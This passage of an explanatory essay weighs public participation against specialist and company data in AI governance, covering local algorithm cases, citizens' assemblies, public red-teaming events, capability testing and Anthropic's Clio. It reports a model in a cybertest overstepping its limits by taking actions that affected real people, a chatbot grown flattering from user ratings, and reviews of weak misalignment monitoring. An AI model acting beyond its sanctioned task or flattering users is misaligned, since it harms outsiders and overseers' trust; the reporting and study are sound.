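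Twelve interviews can't establish how common these problems were. The findings are more credible in one respect, because the interviewees favoured participation and had no obvious reason to play down its effects. But the study only partly supports the argument about power. A bigger budget and better training would remove several of the obstacles without giving the public any authority. The lack of an incentive to be open fits Berliner's argument better, because outsiders can't criticise a company for ignoring advice they don't know it received.

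The study also predates larger company exercises, such as OpenAI's collective alignment exercise on its Model Spec, but critics are still not satisfied. Landemore, a political theorist, advised an OpenAI programme that funded ten experiments in public input in 2023. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she argues that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

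### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena try to explain why participation so often has no effect, even when officials act in good faith. An institution has to record what the public says in a form it can process, such as attendance figures or comments sorted by theme. A worry about data security fits easily into such a record, but a demand to abandon the system doesn't, because officials keep the record to help build and run the system. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, drawing on the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify society to administer it.

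Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents on three cases in the United States. Seven concern facial recognition in Detroit, seven concern police surveillance in Oakland, California, and eight concern Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, which scores families for the risk of maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. The Allegheny documents are the county's 2014 request for bids, a report on the tool's development, an ethical review, two sets of frequently asked questions, studies of how the county introduced the tool and what effects it had, and a 2024 evaluation. For each of the 22 documents, they recorded whose voice appears, how officials describe the public's contribution and justify their decisions, and what is missing.

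The county states in its 2019 FAQ that community engagement has been a priority and that it held six meetings about the project. But the outside stakeholders named in the county's evaluation are professionals and organisations, such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No document lists families with records in the system as participants. At the meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already owned.

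In 2019, researchers working with affected families published the families' more basic objection, which was to the use of poverty as a sign that a child is in danger. The official record never presents this objection as something for the designers to consider. The ethical review shows how officials could miss it. The reviewers found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate tool available, which replaces the question of whether to score families with the question of how well to score them.

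The 2024 evaluation likewise examined accuracy and racial disparities. Independent researchers found that the algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took up a call, and that workers using their own judgement reduced this to 9%. But a tool with no racial disparity could still count poverty against a family.

The Allegheny documents also fit the simpler explanation that the county didn't invite the families, and so nobody in the room raised an objection that record-keepers could have left out. Five of the eight documents predate the 2019 research, so they could hardly have been responses to it. The Detroit and Oakland collections each include a document by a community group, but the Allegheny collection has none, which makes it difficult to tell what officials heard and left out.

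Detroit is a better test, because opponents of the system did speak. In September 2020 the campaigner Tawana Petty told the city council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available". The council renewed the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned Petty's charge of racial injustice into a preference that another preference could outweigh. But Tate may have understood the charge and disagreed with it. Either way, Petty's objection was public and clear, and her side lacked the votes. The case therefore supports the general argument about power more than the specific theory about records.

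Pandey and Saxena add that repeatedly ignoring people harms them by wearing down their sense that they can act at all. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. One person's remark is weak evidence for a general effect, but people who take part in a fruitless consultation do lose time and effort, and the organisers don't bear that loss.

Oakland came closest to giving public feedback power over decisions. By law, its council must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission before it approves any new surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Oakland's police can't lawfully acquire the equipment without this review, whereas Allegheny County was free to ignore what it heard at its meetings. Even so, the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police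 and the City Attorney's Office had failed to provide documents it asked for, which would limit its ability to use its legal power.

### Acceptance without influence

Participation may also change how people feel about a decision without changing the decision. Political scientists use "losers' consent" to mean people's willingness to accept an outcome as legitimate when they don't get their way. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing about other people's experiences could increase losers' consent.

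The researchers recruited 181 online workers and randomly varied both whether a participant gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system and whether they used an interactive display of other people's views. The topics were the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers. People using the display first voted on a proposal, then saw a chart that placed each interviewee according to how strongly an AI model predicted they would support it. They had to open the profiles of three people with different positions, which included recordings of those people describing their lives, before seeing the majority's decision.

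Every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display still rated the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust, and saw other people as more rational and worthy of respect. They were not consistently more curious about their opponents or more willing to engage with them.

So people can become more willing to accept a decision without gaining any influence over it, at least in an experiment. The display gave nobody an extra vote, and no real wage or hiring rule depended on the results. This is partly good news, because a democracy needs the losers of votes to accept most of their defeats. But an agency that had already decided could use a similar display to make its decision more popular. A survey showing that participants found a process fair is therefore poor evidence that they influenced it.

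The effect may not be as strong elsewhere. The participants had cast a vote, which many people affected by AI systems never get to do. They also lost nothing when a decision went against them, and other people's stories may be much less persuasive to a family under investigation.

### Representatives with a formal role

If the problem is a lack of power, the obvious remedy is to give affected people a defined part in the decision. In the Federation of American Scientists proposal, Anna Lenhart uses the Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program as a model. The agency recruits and trains patients, who then help decide how to design clinical trials, which outcomes to measure and whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. The programme dates from the AIDS epidemic, when patients pressed the agency to take their experience into account.

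Lenhart wants similar representatives for people subject to AI decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and bail. The General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, would try including these representatives when agencies buy such systems, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would try including them in its standards work. Congress could then write the arrangement into new laws.

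One argument for giving affected people a part in decisions is that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. If two groups of defendants reoffend at different rates, a bail tool can make a "high risk" score equally reliable for both groups, or it can wrongly flag harmless people equally often in both, but it generally can't do both. Technical skill can't settle which matters more. People who might spend months in jail because of a false alarm have a good claim to take part in that choice.

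A trained representative consulted before an agency buys a tool is in a much stronger position than someone who complains afterwards. But the representative doesn't gain a veto, and the agency could hear their objections and buy the tool anyway. Representatives may also come to share the agency's views, since it selects and trains them. Lenhart acknowledges that the drug programme has had to deal with the risks of exploiting participants and of being inaccessible to many people.

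Lenhart's representatives would probably begin at level 1 of the Democracy Levels scale, where decision-makers receive public input but can ignore it. Oakland's ordinance is harder to place because it requires the council to hear the commission and make a finding, but lets the council reject the advice. Most AI consultations do not impose even procedural requirements like these.

### Landemore's assembly on the pace of AI

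The most ambitious remedy concerns how fast AI should improve, a question on which poll respondents and the White House disagree. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Both promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems similar to what employees have.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argues that agreement among executives won't stop the AI race. Each lab worries that its rivals will keep going if it slows down. The American and Chinese governments have the same worry about each other, and American labs and officials use the Chinese threat as their main argument against binding regulation at home.

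Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The hunters in a stag hunt can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

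Some made-up numbers show why the difference matters. The table gives the value to one lab of each combination of choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 3 |

If the lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is always worth 3. The lab should hold back whenever *p* is above 3/4. Anything that raises *p* past that point changes its best choice from racing to holding back, even without a threat.

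Landemore and Tang call this assurance, and say it requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The independent evaluators could check whether a lab is keeping to its pace. But the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival lab has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

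The leading labs and the US and Chinese governments would have to hold back. Landemore and Tang rely on assurance instead of coercion and don't think the world needs a single powerful regulator. They argue that a lab would comply because it believed the others were complying. That belief would bind a lab much less strongly than a law would.

A month earlier, Landemore had separately proposed a global AI constitution, which she said would be binding only in the way that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and violators' reputations would suffer. Landemore adds that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. Those penalties would have real force, but powerful states, which most need persuading, would have to agree to impose them.

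Some of the infrastructure for global assemblies is already being built. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a Global Citizens' Assembly that would start with climate change. It supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign is asking governments to listen to assemblies, but for now it has no way to make them comply.

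### Competence, enforcement and cost

Members of an assembly might not know enough to judge AI. Large parts of the public hold mistaken views about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, so there is little reason to expect better on AI. Supporters reply that assembly members, unlike people answering a poll, are usually paid to spend time on the subject and question experts. This is a good reply, but relying on experts gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses them.

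The pace of AI is an especially difficult subject because experts disagree about what faster progress would lead to. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly would be better suited to setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to deliberate, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. A similar division of labour might work for pace. The assembly would decide how much risk is acceptable in return for faster progress, and specialists would estimate how much risk a given model poses.

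Enforcement is a more serious problem. The stag hunt assumes that every player prefers a shared slowdown to winning alone. Suppose instead that a government values winning alone at 5. If its rival holds back, the government gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so even certainty that its rival would hold back wouldn't change its mind. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that the current administration sees the race this way.

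Verification may fail as well. In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) reports that the executive who proposed the slowdown concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. The promises of access for evaluators came from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. An assembly can't confirm what a Chinese lab is doing if nobody independent can get in.

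Cost is the weakest objection. According to Fulay and colleagues, an in-person assembly often has room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A global one would also have to pay for travel and interpreters, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading AI model.

Time is scarcer than money. In the August essay, Landemore wrote that a full, in-person global process would be the right choice if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be enough time. Work on the constitution would therefore start with a quick consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products, followed by slower discussions between people. This would give AI companies a large role in a process meant to restrain them, and their models may distort what people say. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading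 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person. The later discussions between people are supposed to correct such errors, but they might never happen if time is as short as Landemore fears.

### From pressure to binding rules

Advocates of public feedback reply that people who have no authority over one decision can use what they learn and publish to gain some authority over the next. Landemore makes a version of this argument about the proposed constitution, saying that even an unenforceable norm gives a coalition something to organise around and may gain influence over decades.

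Some campaigns have won the public a hearing. Detroit's campaigners lost the vote in 2020, but in 2021 the council passed an ordinance in direct response to their years of organising. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena note that 25 American jurisdictions had passed a similar law by 2021. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission exists because residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. Patients with AIDS won a hearing from the Food and Drug Administration before it had a formal programme for patient representatives.

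These examples are successful campaigns, so they don't show how often pressure works. Failed campaigns produce no ordinances for researchers to study. The successful ones also involved much more than feedback. People in Detroit and Oakland formed coalitions and kept returning to city hall, which made it politically risky to ignore them. A good set of pooled complaints could have helped them make their case but couldn't have replaced the organising.

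Even a binding rule can leave room to avoid oversight. Detroit's ordinance lets the police skip the council's approval in "exigent circumstances" and lets them define those circumstances. Petty warned at once that repeated extensions could be used to "negate the policy".

A reporting system can create outside pressure on a developer only if people outside the company can see the feedback. If the developer keeps complaints about its chatbot private, campaigners can't take them to a legislator or a journalist.

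## The case for relying on specialists and company data

Other sceptics think the public is the wrong group to ask about many AI decisions. They think specialists should work out what a model can do, and developers can learn from their own records how people use it. Neither method depends on someone happening to notice a fault and fill in a form.

### Lippmann and Dewey

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the classic argument for leaving technical questions to specialists in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He had worked on propaganda in the First World War and seen how easily people could be misled about events they couldn't observe. Under democratic theory, citizens were supposed to have an informed opinion on every public question, but Lippmann wrote that even he, who followed public affairs for a living, couldn't find the time to form one on each.

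He therefore gave the public a smaller job. Specialists and officials would deal with the substance of a problem, while citizens would judge whether those in charge were following the rules and back whoever would enforce or fix those rules. In the case of AI, voters would need to know whether a company ran the tests it promised and did what it said it would do if the model failed them, but not whether the model could help someone design a virus.

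The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He agreed that most research is a job for experts, but thought that experts who never hear what people need will end up running "an oligarchy managed in the interests of the few". He compared citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows that it pinches, and where, even if only the shoemaker knows how to fix it. Citizens have to be able to judge what a study's findings mean for their common problems, even if they couldn't carry out the study themselves. Dewey thought they could learn to do this by organising around a problem that affects them, much as Detroit's campaigners did.

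Dewey's shoe example works best for harms that people can feel. A wearer notices a tight shoe immediately, but a model that could help someone build a weapon hurts nobody until someone uses it that way. Lippmann's argument is much stronger for this kind of harm, because complaints would come only after the disaster.

### Red-teaming by the public

In August 2023, attendees at DEF CON, an annual computer security conference, tried to make leading language models misbehave. The White House had announced that the models' developers would take part. Technology companies usually give this work to security specialists, so opening it to the public revived the question that had divided Lippmann and Dewey.

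Researchers who observed the event and interviewed 28 people involved in red-teaming found that the interviewees had two roles in mind for the public. One role is to give instrumental feedback, which helps improve a system. For example, someone finds a prompt that makes an image generator produce gore, and the developer adds it to a set of tests. The other is to give deliberative feedback, which is part of public oversight and concerns what a system is for and who should control it. Artists give deliberative feedback when they object that companies trained image generators on their work without consent or payment, and fixing the generators' mistakes wouldn't resolve that objection.

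Adversarial Nibbler, a competition to find prompts that make image generators fail, mainly collected instrumental feedback. An event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, was more deliberative and combined testing with discussion of how AI might be used in Black residents' lives. The DEF CON event had elements of both approaches.

The interviews partly support sceptics' doubts about instrumental feedback. One organiser said somebody always does far better than everyone else in these contests. A participant in Tulsa thought most people in the room were beginners and compared the event to giving caviar to a baby. If a few skilled people find most of the faults, a company could hire them instead. Ordinary users' feedback can also make a product worse, as when their ratings helped make ChatGPT too flattering in 2025.

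None of this counts against deliberative feedback, because being good at breaking an image generator doesn't make someone a better judge of whether artists deserve payment.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The case for specialists is clearest in tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. Testers must know enough to recognise a dangerous answer, and they often need a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A public competition to extract instructions for a weapon could spread those instructions.

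Specialists don't always get a definite answer either. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, tried it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR couldn't find the upper limit of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. A member of the public couldn't have done better, but this was still an informed estimate rather than a measurement, and METR had to base it partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

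Expert tests can also go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off and it had internet access, which was standard at the institute then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default.

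This is a good reason not to let amateurs run such tests. But it also means the tests affected people nobody had consulted. Internet access makes a test more realistic and puts outsiders at risk. Security experts can estimate that risk, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to accept it on other people's behalf.

### Evidence the public can't see

Some evidence about AI systems is confidential, so the public can't evaluate it however much time people have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, has a public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That section covers the risk that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend and causes a catastrophe.

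Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even careful readers of the public version would therefore have been too reassured, however many of them there were.

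Companies can have respectable reasons for secrecy. Anthropic withheld details of some weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and training data, since a future model could learn from them how to avoid being caught. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could "accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping such information from competitors.

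Anthropic seems to have removed more from its risk report than it needed to. It had its model Claude write a critique of the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the critique objected that Anthropic had completely removed one especially informative incident when a more abstract account was possible. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

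Secrecy is also a problem for Lippmann's position, because it can stop the public from doing even the small job he left it. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its public risk report, the company stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Lippmann thought outsiders could judge questions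 such as whether a company has crossed its own threshold, but here they needed the private version to do so.

The public could instead trust METR to check on its behalf. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

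METR's record is better than this criticism might suggest, since it is evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support the claim that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions. However, METR can't make Anthropic act, so it is in much the same position as the people who attended Allegheny County's meetings, though with far better information.

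Confidential evidence can go to legislators as well as to an evaluator the company chooses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for giving METR so much access and also wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Legislators could then question the specialists on the public's behalf without publishing anything that would help a rival.

### What a developer can learn from conversations

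A developer also has records of what people type into its product. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations with Claude without having staff read them. An AI model first records a few details of each conversation, such as its language and the user's task, and leaves out private information. Clio converts the task description into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks get similar numbers, and uses these to sort the conversations into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose summary still reveals private information. Clio then arranges the remaining clusters into broader categories that analysts can browse.

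The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, far less than a sizeable survey.

Clio can find problems that no user would report. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless on its own, but the accounts were part of a spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs or with monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and those users may never have known they were flagged.

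In principle, a developer could analyse every conversation this way. Clio's published results cover much less, because they come from samples of conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude and exclude business customers. They would normally exclude a school district's AI teaching assistant or a hospital's note-taking product. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it relaxes some limits by including some business traffic, keeping small clusters and allowing results to be traced to individual accounts.

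The privacy rules also hide rare faults. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum, a fault would have to occur at least once in every 20,000 conversations to get its own cluster in a sample of a million. A fault that occurs once in every 100,000 would appear about ten times in the sample, too few to form a cluster. But if the product handles 30 million conversations a month, about 300 would contain the fault, and if someone noticed and reported it in one in 20 of those, the developer would receive 15 reports. Clio also doesn't support analysis by location, so it would be hard to use it to single out the bad election advice in Sri Lanka unless the language or topic identified it.

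Conversation records also stop when the conversation ends. They contain a patient's symptoms and the chatbot's advice, but usually not whether the patient went to hospital. When a chatbot tells someone they are a "chosen one", the developer has the messages but no record of how the messages affected that person's partner. Someone who felt humiliated by an answer may just close the window, and a family given a risk score by a county has no conversation to record because it never typed anything. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't observe real-world effects, and they recommend combining it with user surveys and other studies.

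Finally, the developer chooses which questions to ask of the data and which answers to publish. Tamkin and colleagues write that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when that would serve the public interest. Clio can therefore help Anthropic fix Claude, but it does little for a county or a legislator unless Anthropic shares the results or the law requires it to.

### How likely and how acceptable

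Experts are much better than the public at estimating how likely a technical failure is, but they can be badly wrong. In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

Even a perfect estimate of a model's risk isn't enough to decide how much risk to accept. If virologists agreed that releasing a model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious outbreak, they would have no special authority to decide whether the benefits were worth that risk. Experts and the public often weigh the risks and benefits of AI differently, so leaving the decision to experts means adopting their values.

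Values also affect which risks experts study. Anthropic's risk report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out job losses and false information from chatbots. A report about catastrophes may be right to omit them, but a warehouse worker might have chosen different risks.

The system that allocates donated kidneys in the United States shows how closely facts and values can be connected. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the dispute over its algorithm, which weighs factors such as a patient's age and medical history. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first but later had to share it with patients and donors' families. Medical expertise could help predict how long each patient would live with a new kidney, but not decide whether a young patient's extra years should count for more than an older patient's need.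 This kind of participation is slow, and the participants took about a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept, but it did handle a highly technical system.

### Which decisions need whom

Some decisions that advocates of public feedback hope to influence depend more on technical facts than others. The table lists the most technical first. The order is a judgement, and particular cases will differ.

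| Decision | What specialists and company data can tell | What depends on values or experience |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator sets detailed testing requirements | Which tests reliably detect a dangerous capability | How much risk is tolerable |
| A developer withdraws a faulty model | How common the fault is and whether a repair works | How badly it affects people, and what users would lose |
| A developer releases a new model | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |
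| A public body buys a system | Its accuracy, its cost and its error rates for different groups | Which errors matter most, and whether staff and clients can live with it |
| Researchers choose what to build or test | What is feasible | Which problems deserve the effort |
| A developer writes rules for a model's behaviour | Whether the model follows a rule and what side effects it has | What the model should do when people disagree about right and wrong |
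| A legislature decides whether agencies may score families | How often the scores are wrong and what happens afterwards | Whether the state should treat families this way at all |

Public reports are still useful near the top of the table, because someone has to notice a fault before a developer can measure it. Technical evidence also matters near the bottom, since a legislature can't judge a tool fairly without knowing how often it is wrong.

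The decision to release a new model is the hardest to assign to either specialists or the public. If tests showed clearly that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, almost everyone would want the developer to hold it back, and the decision would rest on the specialists' finding. But results are often less clear. METR, for example, judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but that they might have crossed an early-warning threshold. Whether to proceed then depends on how cautious to be and who would be harmed by a mistake.

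## Are the public's experiences really unheard?

Advocates of public feedback often start by complaining that nobody hears what happens to people who use AI or live with its effects. Critics who think the real problem is power doubt this, because they believe companies and officials often know about these experiences already. The two sides may be using "unheard" differently. It can mean that nobody collects people's experiences, that those who collect them don't pass them to anyone with authority, or that someone with authority reads them and does nothing.

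Being unheard and being ignored need different solutions. Dr Sharma, the fictional doctor in Mumbai, has no channel to the people who train the chatbot, so a reporting form might help her. A form would not have helped Tawana Petty, who told Detroit's city council directly that its facial recognition was racially biased, because the council heard her and renewed the contract anyway.

Experiences also differ from opinions. Losing benefits because of a computer error is an experience, while telling a pollster that AI will be bad for society is giving an opinion, which may come from experience or from the news. Most of the available figures measure opinions.

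### The gap between experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, only 24% expected to benefit, while 43% expected to be harmed and a third weren't sure.

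Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. No reliable figures on the whole profession exist, so Pew couldn't weight the answers to match it, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

Pew has since surveyed the public twice more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) uses a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) uses a June survey of 3,488. The table shows the newer results beside the older ones.

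| | AI experts, 2024 | US adults, 2024 | US adults, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% | 9% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% | 71% |
| Use, or have used, a chatbot | 98% | 33% | 49% |

Many more people now use chatbots, but the public hasn't become more positive about AI. Concern has risen most among adults under 30. In 2024, 39% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, and by June 2026, 55% were. Young adults use AI more than older people do, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their worry.

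In February 2026, 31% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally and 23% a positive one. The 31% may not be an improvement on the 43% who expected harm in 2024, because the newer question let people answer "equally positive and negative", and 27% did. Neither 2026 survey included a sample of experts, whose views may also have changed a great deal since 2024.

A few of Pew's questions came closer to measuring experience. In *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, a chapter of the same study, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 59% of the public and 46% of experts felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Among chatbot users, 61% of experts had found chatbots extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Experts may just be better at using chatbots, but a developer who assumes that customers get as much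 out of the product as colleagues do will often be wrong.

Experts also think people use AI more often than people themselves report. While 79% of experts thought that people in the United States interact with it several times a day or more, only 27% of adults said they did. The public's figure is probably too low, because people often use AI without noticing, for instance when it chooses what appears in their social media feed. If so, many people couldn't report a problem with AI because they wouldn't know that AI was involved.

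### Why disagreement doesn't prove that nobody listens

The gap in these figures may mean that experts aren't listening, but it could also arise between people who understand each other very well. Rob Wiblin seemed to favour the first explanation when he hosted an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam about the research for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. He called it remarkable how far "we're just completely out of touch".

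One reason is that the two groups have different prospects. An AI researcher who expects to benefit personally and a cashier who expects the opposite are probably both right. About three-quarters of each group thought AI would lead to fewer jobs for cashiers.

Experts can also listen to an opinion and reject it for good reasons. In 2024, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public. A researcher who has studied self-driving vehicles shouldn't change that forecast just because most people disagree.

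Most people who present papers at conferences don't decide when to release a model or what the law requires. On regulation, the experts largely agree with the public. More than half of each group were more worried that the government would do too little about AI than that it would go too far, so if officials are ignoring the public on this point, they are also ignoring the experts.

Pew's question about whose views count is better evidence that AI's designers listen to some groups more than others. Three-quarters of the experts thought that designers consider men's views at least fairly well, but only 44% thought the same about women's views. About three-quarters thought designers account well for the views of White adults, half thought so for Asian adults, and still fewer for Black or Hispanic adults. These are impressions rather than measurements of what designers do, but they come from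 people who know the field and reflect poorly on their own profession.

### When researchers want the public involved

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies. The response rate was only 7.6%, and researchers interested in AI's social effects were probably more likely to answer.

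The results resemble Pew's, with 87% of the researchers thinking AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 official survey. The two groups agreed much more about harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top. The researchers' next concern was less social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service, an everyday problem that people learn about from dealing with chatbots.

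*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey, concludes that researchers "want the public involved downstream, not upstream", meaning they would rather hear from people about how AI is used than about what to develop. The report adds that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, which blames people's worries about a technology on their failure to understand it.

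The answers to an open question fit that description. When the team asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, 5.4% of those who answered mentioned the public's misunderstanding of it, and 0.1% mentioned the public's lack of involvement. The question allowed for only one worry, so many more may care about involvement without putting it first. Two-thirds also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

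This is mixed news for advocates of public feedback. A researcher who wants to hear from people once a system is in use should welcome reports of faults, but a researcher who attributes complaints to ignorance may read those reports and dismiss them. Neither attitude gives the public a say in whether to build the system.

The British public seems to want more than that, at least from government. In research by Nesta, a UK innovation charity, 52% leaned towards requiring a public consultation before the public sector introduces AI, while 20% thought experts were better equipped to decide. Four in five thought consultation was important or essential for the health service. These answers don't directly contradict the UCL team's findings, because Nesta asked about public services and the UCL team asked about AI research.

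### Experiences that nobody collects

Many people say AI has already harmed them or exposed them to harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. In the survey, 67% said they had experienced some form of harm from AI a few times, and 39% said they had experienced it many times.

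The 67% figure is closer to the share of people who run into harmful material online than to the share harmed by an AI system. The institutes asked about four types of online material that "may have been AI-generated": scams, deepfakes, false information, and content that promotes violence, abuse or hate. For each type, at least 20% of people weren't sure whether AI had produced what they saw.

Harms of this kind are also hard to report to an AI developer. Someone who loses money to a fake video of a celebrity usually doesn't know which company's model made it, and may never have used an AI product. They can complain to their bank, the police or the website that showed the video, but a feedback button inside a chatbot doesn't help them.

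The same survey contains stronger evidence that some experiences go uncollected. While 93% of respondents had heard of driverless cars, only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits and 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, though both were already in use. A claimant who doesn't know that AI helped assess their case may complain about the decision but can't report a fault in the AI.

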